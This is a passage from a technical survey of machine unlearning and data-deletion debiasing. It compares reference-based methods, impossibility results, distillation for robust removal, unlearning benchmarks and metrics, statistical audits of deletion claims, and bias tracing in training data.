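| NPO | 71 | 30 | 76 |
| RMU | 92 | 8 | 94 |

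RMU does best in the first and last columns but worst in the middle one, because it often makes the model refuse to answer. A retrained model would not refuse, so the refusals could reveal which authors were removed.

A score of 42% in the middle column may be better than it looks. The retrained model scored 99% only because the judge compared its answers with themselves. It was trained without data on the missing authors, so a second retrained model would probably produce different made-up details and score much lower. Without that second model, nobody can tell how close MSA comes to the best possible score.

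Another test used questions with definite answers. Rezaei and colleagues trained a Llama model on false statements about real people and places, which lowered its accuracy on questions about them from 64.8% to 44.3%. A method that matches the reference should restore the lost knowledge. MSA raised accuracy to 64.0%, while the best of the other methods reached 49.2%. A method that combined gradient ascent on the false statements with gradient descent on retained data lowered accuracy to 26.1%, because making a false statement less likely provides no information about which statement is true.

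MSA suits data that arrived late in training. If the insurance company fine-tuned a general model on its claims, the general model can serve as the checkpoint. MSA is harder to use for the textbook, because the checkpoint must predate the first copy and pretraining usually mixes documents at random. That checkpoint could be very early, and the results above get worse the further back the checkpoint is.

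*Rewind-to-Delete* (2024) uses checkpoints differently, to obtain a formal guarantee. It returns to the weights from shortly before the end of training and continues training from there without the deleted data. Because those weights still reflect the deleted data, the method adds random noise to the final weights to hide the data's remaining influence. If nobody saved a checkpoint, it reconstructs one by undoing the last training steps one at a time.

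### Unseen data as a stand-in

To the reference model, a forgotten example is just another input it has never seen. Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt (2026), in *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning*, therefore take the target from how the original model treats images that really were left out of its training. Their method, ReGUn, works in batches:

1. Draw a batch from the forget set and count how many images belong to each class.
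2. Draw held-out images with the same class counts, and average the original model's predicted probabilities over them.
3. Train the model toward that average on every image in the forget batch, while also training it normally on retained images.

With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images in the forget set, the original classifier labeled all the forgotten images correctly, a retrained one labeled 94.3% correctly, and ReGUn's labeled 96.7% correctly. A membership inference test, where 50 is no better than guessing, scored 59.5 on the original model, 50.2 on the retrained one and 51.0 on ReGUn's. However, ReGUn's accuracy on new images was 90.6%, about three points below the retrained model's. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of images, ReGUn was closest to retraining when 10% or 50% of the data was to be forgotten, but all the approximate methods were further from retraining than on CIFAR-10.

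The method needs no extra training runs, but its target is only roughly right. If a batch is half cats and half dogs, every image in it gets a target of about half cat and half dog, which no good classifier would assign to a clear photograph of a cat. A model that matched this target exactly would be far from the reference. Developers therefore still have to decide when to stop, choosing the number of steps and the balance between the two kinds of training so that the model stays well short of the target.

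ReGUn also assumes that the forgotten images resemble the held-out ones. This is true in Mirlach and colleagues' experiments because they chose their forget sets at random. But people who ask for deletion may have unusual records, which a retrained model would predict less well than typical unseen data. If the forget set covers a whole subject, held-out text on that subject doesn't help, because the original model learned the subject, unlike the reference model.

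### When the order of training matters

Gradient ascent also magnifies differences between models. Two versions of the toy model might output 10 and 10.1. Each ascent step on the 22 moves both outputs 10% farther from 22, so the difference between them also grows by 10%. After 50 steps, the difference has grown by a factor of 1.1^50 ≈ 117, from 0.1 to about 11.7.

This is the core of the ridge regression theorem in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, where two models with more weights than examples train on the same data in opposite orders. A penalty in each stage keeps the weights near the values they had after the previous stage, so the final weights depend on the order. Let Δ₀ be the difference between the two models' weights before unlearning and Δ_t the difference after t steps of ascent. Both models use the same forgotten labels, which cancel when one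 update is subtracted from the other, leaving

Δ_t = (I + M)^t Δ₀, with M = (2η/k) · XᵀX.

X contains the k forgotten examples, η is the step size, and I is the identity matrix. The part of the difference in the span of the forgotten examples grows exponentially, while the rest stays the same. With enough varied test inputs, the gap between the models' predictions eventually grows exponentially too.

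The paper tested for the same effect in five language models with about 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. Each went through four stages of fine-tuning: general instructions, TOFU, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusal stage was placed in each of the four positions, while the other three stages kept their order. The experimenters then removed the refusals with gradient ascent, NPO or a simplified version of NPO, using only the forget set.

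They scored forgetting by how far the log probability of a refusal fell. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model under gradient ascent, the scores were 7.9, 5.3, 6.3 and 0.2 when the refusals had come first, second, third and last, respectively. A fall of 7.9 makes a refusal about 2,700 times less likely, and a fall of 0.2 about 1.2 times. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last. Side effects also varied with position. Under gradient ascent, the change in accuracy on GSM8K, the mathematics test, differed between positions by 24 percentage points for the 13-billion-parameter Llama model and by 28 points for the largest Qwen model.

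The order also affected how widely the forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, a model learned a refusal and two differently worded agreements to each unsafe request, then unlearned one of the agreements. In the two orders where the model had learned the targeted agreement first, the other agreement also became less likely. In the remaining four possible orders, only the targeted agreement did.

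Some of these differences may be noise. The paper repeated the main experiment with several seeds only for the smallest Qwen model. Results from different seeds were close at first but diverged as unlearning went on.

The theorem is a weaker objection if each training order has its own reference. Gradient ascent might then bring each model close to its own reference after a different number of steps, and the theorem rules out only a fixed, large number of steps that suits both models. Having to find the right number of steps for each model is another form of the missing-target problem.

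This objection is weaker against the main experiments. The three remaining stages always came in the same order, and the optimizer restarted at each stage, so deleting the refusals leaves the same training for all four models. They therefore share one reference, and four very different results can't all match it. But that reference model was never trained, so the results don't show how far each model was from it, or whether any was close enough.

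The impossibility result doesn't cover datamodel matching, MSA, ReGUn or NPO with retained data, because they all use more than gradients on the forget set. Rezaei and colleagues tested MSA on a model that had trained on TOFU and then on about 20 million tokens of web text. They compared the modified model with a reference that went through the same stages in the same order, but without the forgotten authors. When MSA used a checkpoint from before TOFU, the modified model avoided the true answer on 83% of questions about those authors, the same share as the reference. When it used a checkpoint from after TOFU, the share was 73%.

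### The same outputs from different weights

Suppose a method completely solved the missing-target problem, so that the original model produced the same outputs as the reference model. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the two models would then be equivalent for safety purposes.

In one experiment, researchers trained a 100-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model of the same size on the English alone. They then trained two students to copy the reference model's predictions on both English and Korean text. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as the reference.

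Lee and colleagues then ran a relearning test, which measures how quickly a removed ability returns with brief further training. They trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, at ten learning rates and recorded the fastest recovery at each point. The student that had started as the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, but the student that had started from random weights took about as long as the reference model. The results were similar for a 300-million-parameter model when the goal was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

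The two students had learned from the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Training the bilingual model to stop predicting Korean apparently changed how it used its knowledge of Korean but left much of that knowledge in place. Oracle matching, which takes little computation, may also leave knowledge in place. Georgiev and colleagues concluded from their results that a model with nearly the reference's outputs exists close to the original weights, and weights that close may keep much of what the original model learned.

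Both students would satisfy a specification that covers only outputs. Such a specification may be enough for the insurance company, whose customers can only send queries. It isn't enough for a developer that wants its model to lack knowledge of dangerous chemistry and publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model. That developer could also require the modified model to match the reference after both receive the same further training. The (ε, δ) definition already covers this when it applies to weights, because it limits the probability of every set of models, including the set of models that relearn Korean within 100 steps.

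### What lasting removal costs

Lee and colleagues suppressed an unwanted ability with an ordinary unlearning method, then distilled each suppressed model by training a randomly initialized network to copy its outputs. The new networks relearned the ability much more slowly than the suppressed models did, and in some cases about as slowly as a model retrained on filtered data. The suppression step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

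This remedy makes removal last longer, but it doesn't supply the missing target. One of the suppression methods pushed the model toward giving every possible next token the same probability on Korean text. A model never trained on Korean wouldn't necessarily do that, so the copy may resist relearning as well as the reference does but give different outputs.

Distilling into a new network takes about as much training as building one. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed a method called UNDO, which damages the suppressed model instead of discarding it. The method shrinks all the weights and adds random noise:

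θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N,

where N is noise of the kind used to initialize a new network and β sets its scale. When α is 0, nothing changes. When α and β are both 1, the result is a new network. The damaged model then trains on the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of the performance worth keeping, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

Damaging the model more slowed relearning but required more repair. For Korean, an α of 0.2 made a noticeable difference, while multiplication and division needed at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute that retraining took. Oracle matching needed less than 5% of the retraining compute to match a retrained model's outputs, although that result was for image classifiers.

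The results were weaker on a realistic task. Lee and colleagues used UNDO to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. UNDO slowed relearning, but scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods had a similar tradeoff. Lee and colleagues suspect the cause was too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much data as pretraining used.

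*Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, draws a stronger conclusion. The author suspects that no method will ever remove an ability both robustly and with little compute, because networks store abilities in weights that serve many purposes. The post presents this as a personal view, without formal proof. It adds that developers already distill large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run, so suppressing an ability just before distillation would take little extra compute.

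The evidence for this view comes mainly from broad abilities in small models, such as Korean, which made up half of the bilingual model's training data. A single claim file is a much smaller and narrower forget set. It may leave only slight traces in the weights, and a relearning test that trained on the file would teach the settlement figure to any model, even one that had never seen the file.

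## Testing whether a model matches the reference

A developer who has modified a model needs evidence that it now behaves like the reference. The reference model would answer some questions about the forgotten data correctly, so the easiest test, counting the modified model's wrong answers to those questions, is not enough to show that the two match.

### When a score of zero is a miss

A 2023 competition asked teams to take an image classifier that predicted people's age groups and make it forget some of the people in its training photographs. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) reports that models retrained without those people's photographs still classified 85.6% of them correctly. A modified model that got them all wrong would be 85.6 percentage points below the retrained models' accuracy. The original model, which was about 99% accurate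 on its training data, would be only about 13 points above it.

A language model can score above zero on questions about data it never trained on. Many tests score a model's answers with ROUGE, a measure of word overlap. In the version used for TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), the score is the share of the correct answer's words that the model's answer contains in the same order. One correct answer is "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." A model that knows nothing about this author might guess "Romance" in a sentence of the same form. It would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8, while "I don't know" would score zero. Maini, Feng and colleagues found that a Llama model that had never trained on the invented authors scored 0.36 on average, so a developer who pushes a model's score to zero has pushed it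 below the reference's score.

Yoon and colleagues examined which parts of four common benchmarks involve a retrained model.

| Benchmark | What the model should forget | Forgetting scores that use a retrained model | Forgetting scores that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors | Forget quality | None of the main scores |
| MUSE | News articles or the Harry Potter novels | Privacy leakage | Recall of text, recall of facts |
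| RWKU | Real-world knowledge | None | Questions, adversarial prompts, membership inference |
| WMDP | Hazardous biology, chemistry and cyber security | None | Accuracy on questions |

The RWKU and WMDP benchmarks can show that a developer has suppressed some knowledge, but not that the model matches a reference. A reference model trained on ordinary biology would presumably answer some WMDP questions correctly, so the model with the lowest score may not be the closest to it.

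*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) mixes the two approaches. It puts the Harry Potter novels in the forget set and articles from a fan wiki in the retain set. A model retrained with the wiki could probably answer many questions about the plot, yet *MUSE* treats a lower score on questions about the novels as better forgetting.

Its privacy score does use the reference. A membership inference test gives every text a score for how likely it is to be training data. The AUC is the probability that a random forgotten text scores higher than a random held-out one, and privacy leakage is

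(AUC of the modified model − AUC of the retrained model) / AUC of the retrained model.

If the retrained model's AUC is 0.5, an AUC of 0.9 for the tested model gives a leakage of 0.8, and an AUC of 0.1 gives −0.8. Both are failures, because a text that is unusually unfamiliar to the model also stands out. Most of the eight methods that Lee and colleagues tested reduced recall of the texts and facts to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage.

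### TOFU's forget quality

TOFU compares a modified model with one fine-tuned without the forgotten authors. For each question q, it calculates a truth ratio:

R = average of P(wrong answer | q)^(1/length) / P(correct answer | q)^(1/length).

The average is over several wrong answers, and the correct answer is a paraphrase of the one used in training. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so long and short answers are comparable. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 per token and the wrong ones 0.15, R is 0.25. A model that knows nothing about the author should give correct and wrong answers about the same probability, so R should be near 1.

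The benchmark then collects both models' ratios for all the forgotten questions and applies a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every value, the test compares the share of each model's ratios that fall below it, and it takes the largest difference. The test's p-value, which the benchmark calls forget quality, estimates how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution.

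A low p-value is good evidence that the models differ, but a high one shows only that the test did not detect a difference. Later work such as *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024) nevertheless counts any value above 0.05 as successful unlearning. The p-value also depends on the number of questions. TOFU has 20 questions per author and forget sets of 2, 10 or 20 authors. Under Maini and colleagues' formula, a gap of 0.2 has a p-value of about 0.4 on the smallest set (40 questions) and about 2 × 10^−7 on the largest (400 questions), so the same gap would count as successful unlearning only on the smallest set.

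Maini and colleagues checked that models that should match pass the test. Models fine-tuned on 90%, 95% and 99% of the authors gave p-values between 0.77 and 0.99 when compared on authors that none of them were trained on. But a model that produces gibberish can also pass, because it may give correct and incorrect answers similarly low probabilities. They therefore pair forget quality with a separate score for the model's remaining abilities.

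Even with that second score, a model can do well and still be far from the reference. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove 1% of the authors from a Llama model. The logarithm of the p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, an apparent improvement, but the model still reproduced answers about a forgotten author word for word. When they replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the figure fell to −31.05. The model failed the usual threshold in every case, but the score could still mislead someone who used it to rank methods or to decide whether one is improving.

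### Comparing whole distributions of answers

Cho and colleagues propose a measure called FADE, which does not depend on a fixed list of answers. They sample 100 answers to each question from the reference model and 100 from the modified one, then calculate how much less likely each answer is under the other model. With p for the reference model's probabilities and q for the modified model's, FADE is

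E[log p(x)/q(x)], for x drawn from p, plus E[log q(x)/p(x)], for x drawn from q.

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. To allow for retraining noise, FADE was also calculated between reference models trained with different seeds.

One question is about the profession of an invented author's father. Three reference models, none trained on that author, gave the answer "a respected dermatologist in Taipei" probabilities of about 15%, 41% and 18%. A model modified with NPO gave it a probability of about one in ten trillion, so it no longer guesses plausibly as the reference models do.

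None of the five methods tested on TOFU brought the model's distance from the reference close to the gap between seeds, and two of them, including gradient ascent, left the model further from the reference than it started. Another method produced a model that had nearly perfect forget quality on the largest forget set and kept its other abilities, but that model usually answered the question about the father by repeating the word "the" many times.

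Image generators showed a similar pattern. When asked for Van Gogh's style, models retrained without it drew in a consistent but wrong style. When models unlearned the style by either of two methods, a classifier failed to recognize it in at least 98% of their pictures, but those pictures often had no particular style. FADE, which measures the difference from a retrained model, was 108 before unlearning and rose to 328 with one method and 209 with the other. Between retrained models, it was about 2.

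Because FADE averages logarithms, a few answers that one model gives almost no probability can dominate it. A large value therefore shows that the models differ, but not whether the difference matters to users. FADE also requires a reference model, which in these experiments took only some fine-tuning to make.

### Recovering what bad data overwrote

The false-facts test of model state arithmetic measured whether a modified model regained its earlier factual knowledge. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *RESTOR* on this idea. They started with a Llama model that correctly answered 65% of questions about 1,051 facts concerning 50 real people and other entities. They then trained it on 3,000 passages containing false facts, such as that Nelson Mandela was born in the United States, and applied unlearning methods to the result. Because the false passages came last in training,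 the model saved before that stage serves as the reference, so no retraining is needed.

The most informative questions are those that the model answered correctly before training on the false passages and incorrectly afterward. After unlearning, the model may return to the correct answer, keep the false one, or give a new wrong answer. A test that checks only whether the false answer has disappeared would count a new wrong answer as a success. Gradient ascent often replaced the false answers with new wrong ones, while NPO restored the true answers in most cases. Recovery was easier for facts that the original model had been confident about, and harder when the passages mixed the false facts with unrelated text.

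These results may depend heavily on the set-up. In the model state arithmetic test, which also used a Llama model, no method other than model state arithmetic recovered more than about a quarter of the lost accuracy. RESTOR also helps little with the insurance claim, because a model trained without the claimant's file has no correct settlement figure to recover.

### Telling many models apart

The tests above compare one modified model with one or a few references. The (ε, δ) definition compares distributions of models, so testing it directly requires many models of each kind. An auditor trains them, looks for a rule that distinguishes the modified models from the retrained ones, and uses the rule's error rates to estimate ε.

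Let α be the share of retrained models that the rule wrongly labels as modified, and β the share of modified models that it misses. These rates obey the same two limits as a test of a differentially private model. Solved for ε, the limits give

ε ≥ max{ log((1 − δ − α)/β), log((1 − δ − β)/α) }.

Suppose δ is negligible and a rule wrongly labels 5% of the retrained models as modified and 20% of the modified models as retrained. The two logarithms are log(0.95/0.20) = 1.56 and log(0.80/0.05) = 2.77, so ε must be at least 2.77. A better rule might raise this lower bound.

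The competition, held at NeurIPS 2023, used this kind of audit. The forget set held about 2% of the training photographs, and no person's photographs were split between the forget and retain sets. The organizers ran each team's method 512 times on one original model and compared the results with 512 retrained models. For every forgotten photograph, they recorded each model's confidence in the correct age group, tried many thresholds for separating the unlearned models from the retrained ones, and kept the highest estimate of ε. A photograph's points halved with each increase of 0.5 in its ε. The final score was the average of these points, reduced if the method had lowered accuracy on the retained or test photographs.

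The competition attracted 1,121 teams. Most of the leading methods first damaged the model, by resetting some of its weights or adding noise, and then repaired it by training on the retained photographs. Several of these methods beat the best published ones in a later comparison with up to 1,024 models of each kind. The entry with the best forgetting score reset 99% of the weights in most layers, and it also lost the most points for reduced accuracy.

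Triantafillou and colleagues note that the teams developed their entries for this particular score, whereas the published methods may have had other goals. Only some of the winners kept their lead on a dataset of handwritten characters. To save computation, the competition also started every run from a single original model, which underrated one of the leading methods. The variation between training seeds makes this unsurprising. Other ways of saving computation barely changed the ranking.

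Methods with similar average accuracy on the forgotten photographs sometimes had very different audit scores. A model that matches the retrained model's 85.6% accuracy may therefore still differ from it considerably on individual photographs. But the audit takes far more computation than the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid, so it makes sense only if a method that passes on one forget set can be trusted on others.

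### How many models an audit needs

Suppose an auditor has 100 models of each kind, and a rule chosen in advance separates them perfectly. The observed error rates are zero, so the formula gives an infinite ε. The true rates may not be zero, however. If the true rate were r, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 models would be (1 − r)^100, which falls to 5% when r is about 2.95%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that each rate is at most 2.95%, and the strongest conclusion is

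ε ≥ log((1 − 0.0295)/0.0295) ≈ 3.5.

The table gives this limit for other numbers of models, with δ = 0.

| Models of each kind | Highest ε that perfect separation can prove |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 512 | 5.1 |
| 1,024 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of models raises the largest ε that an audit can disprove by only about 2.3. If a developer claims ε = 8, an auditor needs about 9,000 models of each kind to have any chance of disproving it, even if the method does nothing. The competition based its rankings on the observed error rates, without correcting for sampling error. It set ε to infinity when a rule made no errors of either kind, and ignored the rule when only one error rate was zero.

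A passed audit is less conclusive than a failed one. The auditor may have tried weak rules, looked at the wrong outputs or chosen a forget set that was easy to remove. An audit can also miss rare failures. If a method leaves the model unchanged in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will include no such failure. An audit of outputs also doesn't test what someone who stole the weights could learn from them, or how quickly the model would relearn the data.

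### Many guesses from each model

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, get more evidence from each run by testing many deletions at once. Their audit works as follows:

1. Divide the data that might be forgotten into batches, and choose half of them at random.
2. Train a model on the retain set and the chosen batches, then unlearn those batches.
3. Examine the result and guess which batches it had trained on, skipping the most doubtful ones.
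4. Repeat, and convert the average number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε.

If the unlearning worked, an auditor should not be able to distinguish a batch that the model learned and then unlearned from one it was never trained on. The auditor knows the code, the starting weights and the order of the data, and practices on 50 other runs before guessing.

In the main experiment, each of the 4,500 batches was a single image from CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and the auditor made 3,000 guesses in each of ten runs. Further training on the retained images gave a lower bound of 81.5, and gradient ascent followed by such training gave 79.5. By the paper's formula, a bound of about 80 requires roughly 66% of the guesses to be correct, compared with 50% by chance. The bound is high because it is almost impossible to reach that success rate over thousands of guesses by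 luck. It applies to the removal of about 2,250 images together and does not mean that anyone could easily detect a particular image.

The highest bound, 142.5, came from a method whose proof of unlearning requires a convex loss (one that curves upward everywhere). A neural network's loss isn't convex, so the guarantee never applied. Methods with guarantees that do cover neural networks had much lower bounds. One had a bound of about zero, even with settings that allowed an ε of 100,000.

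That near-zero result could mean that the method removes data far better than its guarantee requires, or that the audit is weak. Sarmasarkar and colleagues investigated this with two simple convex problems and about 200,000 test models. When the guaranteed ε was 5, a more conventional audit found lower bounds of only 0.29 and 1.45, so some of the gap remains even in simple cases with a lot of data. Results also varied between tasks. On a model of Shakespeare's text, gradient ascent had a bound of only 0.17.

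The calculation assumes δ = 0, and with this many guesses, even a δ of 10^−10 would make it uninformative. A high bound therefore refutes a claim with no allowance for failure, but not necessarily one with a small allowance. The audit also compares the modified model only with other models put through the same unlearning method, never with a retrained one, so a method that always returned the same useless model would pass.

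### Membership inference needs the same reference

A membership inference test can be run without a reference model, because it examines only the model in question. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) describes a simple version that labels an example as training data if the model's loss on it is low enough. But a result is convincing only if the test has a low false-positive rate. Measuring that rate requires models that were never trained on the data being tested, and nobody has those models.

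Suppose the publisher of the chemistry textbook finds that a model predicts the book's text very well. The publisher runs the same test on 100 textbooks published after the model was trained, and it wrongly flags only one. The false-positive rate for newer books is therefore 1%. The rate for the chemistry textbook is how often the test would flag models that were never trained on it, which could be far higher than 1% if the book mostly restates standard material in standard phrases.

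*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that using membership inference as evidence that a model was trained on a particular text is statistically unsound, because an outsider doesn't know what else was in the training set and can't feasibly retrain a large model without the disputed text. The same objection applies to using membership inference to show that unlearning worked. MUSE avoids it by randomly dividing its news articles into forgotten and held-out sets, and by also measuring the retrained model's AUC.

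Zhang and colleagues propose three sound alternatives: inserting special examples called canaries, watermarking the training data, and extracting the data from the model. To use a canary, the publisher of a book could write 1,000 equally plausible sentences containing different random numbers, choose one at random, and print only that one in the book. Later, the publisher ranks all 1,000 by the model's loss. Because the publisher chose the printed sentence at random, it is equally likely to have any rank if the model never trained on the book or a copy of it, so its chance of having the lowest loss is exactly 1 in 1,000. The 999 unused sentences provide the comparison that the missing reference models would have provided.

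The same ranking can test a removal. If the printed sentence still has the lowest loss after unlearning, some of its effect probably remains. If it has the highest, the developer has probably raised its loss above what it would be in a model never trained on it. But a middling rank shows little about the rest of the book, because a sentence with a random number in it may be easier to remove than an explanation of a reaction. The publisher must also keep the canary secret, because a developer who knew which sentence it was could remove only that sentence.

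## Debiasing by reference to a model without the biased data

A developer who wants a less biased model can describe it as one that never learned the bias, but this description has at least three meanings. Suppose an insurance company's data contain equal numbers of claims from men and women, all for the same damage. Every man received $8,000. Half of the women also received $8,000, but prejudiced staff paid the other half only $4,000. A model that predicts the average settlement for each gender outputs $8,000 for men and $6,000 for women. The company could then do any of the following:

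- Train without the biased examples. Deleting the $4,000 claims gives the reference A(D∖S), which predicts $8,000 for everyone.
- Train on altered examples. Adding a copy of every claim with the gender swapped gives the reference A(D′). Men and women now have the same average, so this model predicts $7,000 for everyone.
- Keep the trained model and alter the input. Changing "woman" to "man" on a claim raises the prediction from $6,000 to $8,000, so the model fails. A model that predicted $5,000 for everyone would pass.

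Each of the two retrained models determines what the output should be. The altered input determines only that two outputs should be equal.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. This is a requirement about altered people, not altered training. To state it formally, we need a causal model that describes how a person's features X arise from the protected attribute G, such as gender, and from background factors U. Let Ŷ_{G←g}(U) be the prediction for that person if G were set to g and everything that G affects changed accordingly. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for all values x, g, g′ and y,

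P(Ŷ_{G←g}(U) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ_{G←g′}(U) = y | X = x, G = g).

Changing the gender field alone is not enough. Suppose the causal model includes a pay gap, so that a woman who earns $50,000 would have earned $60,000 as a man. If the insurance model uses income but not gender, changing the gender field does not change its prediction. The model still violates the definition, because the woman would have had a different income as a man, and so a different prediction.

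This target involves no other training run, so for a fixed model the answer doesn't depend on retraining noise. It does depend on the causal model, which is harder to check, because a company with enough computing power can train A(D∖S) but nobody can observe the same claimant as a man. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) describes the same problem for text, where the true counterfactual version of an input is never available. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) adds that someone must first choose which counterfactual worlds to consider and how to judge their closeness to the actual one.

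The requirement may also differ little from an older rule that predictions should have the same distribution in every group. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) in effect equates the two. Applying the requirement also takes information about people that developers often lack. According to *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), recent variants can't be applied directly when demographic data are incomplete.

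### Which documents carry a bias

To train a model without the biased examples, a developer must find them. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, did this for word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that related words have similar lists. They measured bias with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). For each science or arts word c, let g(c) be its average similarity to male words minus its average similarity to female words. The bias is

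B = (mean of g over science words − mean of g over arts words) / standard deviation of g over both sets.

If the two means are 0.05 and −0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.07, B is 1.14, which is also the average Brunet and colleagues found for embeddings trained on 1.4 million *New York Times* articles.

Brunet and colleagues used GloVe, an embedding method that learns from a table of how often words occur near each other. The table is a sum over documents, so deleting a document means subtracting its counts. An influence function then estimates how the word vectors would change. To make this practical, they treated the model's other parameters as constants, so they could update each word's vector separately. They needed to update only the vectors for the few dozen words in the test.

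They couldn't check the estimates one document at a time because the most influential article changed B by only about 0.5%, while B's standard deviation between training runs was 0.124, or about 11% of its average. Detecting that article's effect would take roughly 7,000 runs per side by the earlier run-count formula. They therefore removed sets of 10 to 10,000 documents, trained five new embeddings without each set, and compared the average bias with the prediction.

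Predicted and actual biases were closely correlated, with r² of at least 0.985 for both tests on both text collections. The targeted deletion sets came from the extremes of the predictions, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve, so the comparison with random deletions is more informative. Of the 40 targeted sets, 38 changed the bias significantly, compared with 2 of the 36 random sets, about as many as chance would produce.

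Removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07% of the collection, reversed the *Times* bias. Removing 10,000 articles chosen for GloVe also lowered the bias of word2vec, a different embedding method, from 1.35 to 0.11. But part of the effect came from a weakness in the test. It included rare words such as "astronomy" and "hers", which moved most when articles were removed, so a few articles could shift the whole score.

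The articles themselves were often unobjectionable. One of those that increased the bias most was an obituary of Kaj Aage Strand, an astronomer at the U.S. Naval Observatory. It counts as "biased data" only because removing it lowers B, so the result the developer wants determines what goes in the forget set. Removing too many such articles reverses the bias, so a model trained without them isn't necessarily neutral.

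### Deleting data to help the worst-served group

In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) say they want to raise a classifier's accuracy on the group for which it is lowest. In one of their tasks, a classifier judges whether the person in a photograph is young or old. Most of the old people in its training data are men and most of the young people are women, so it does badly on old women and young men.

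D3M works as follows:

1. Estimate a coefficient for each training example's effect on each validation example, using the attribution method TRAK.
2. Average the coefficients within each group of validation examples.
3. Combine the group averages, weighting each group in proportion to e^ℓ, where ℓ is the classifier's average loss on that group.
4. Delete every training example whose combined score is negative, and retrain.

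If two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73. A photograph with a coefficient of +0.3 for the first group and −0.2 for the second scores 0.27 × 0.3 − 0.73 × 0.2 = −0.065, so the method deletes it even though it helps the first group more than it hurts the second.

The table gives the accuracy on the worst-served group, in percent. Balancing means deleting random examples until all groups are the same size.

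| Task | Ordinary training | Balancing | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young or old | 56.7 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| Blond or not | 45.9 | 88.3 | 90.0 |
| Land bird or water bird | 57.9 | 85.5 | 87.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 67.2 | 67.8 | 76.0 |

On the age task, balancing deleted 30,000 of the 50,000 photographs, while D3M deleted about 10,000. Balancing also requires a group label for every training example, whereas D3M needs labels only for the much smaller validation set. Many of the photographs with the worst scores had wrong labels, such as "gray hair" for someone who was platinum blond.

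Unlike most unlearning methods, this procedure trains the reference model and deploys it. It saves computation by retraining only once after the deletions are chosen, although Jain and colleagues also trained 100 models on random halves of the data to compute the coefficients.

### Leaving sources out of a language model

Nobody has done the same document by document for a large language model's pretraining data. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) points out that such collections are too big to audit by hand. But researchers can compare models trained with and without whole sources. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their pretraining data. It used two benchmarks, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, which measure how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to its opposite. A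 score of 50% means no overall preference.

Leaving out Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Leaving out FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) similarly warns that reducing one bias can worsen others.

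Each of the 25 models came from a single seed, so some of these changes may be noise. Yahia and colleagues measured the noise on ten 410-million-parameter models trained on the same data with different seeds. The overall CrowS-Pairs score had a standard deviation of 1.21 points. The physical appearance score, which is based on only 72 sentence pairs, differed by 19.44 points, or 14 pairs, between the highest and lowest seeds. If the larger models are about as noisy, the difference between two of their overall scores has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality filter ranked highest raised the overall score by 3.70 points for one collection, which is probably a real effect, and lowered it by 1.85 for another, which could easily be chance.

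Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained nine of those ten models, suspect that the large variation in gender-bias scores reflects unreliable benchmarks more than real differences in bias. If so, a developer would need better tests as well as more runs.

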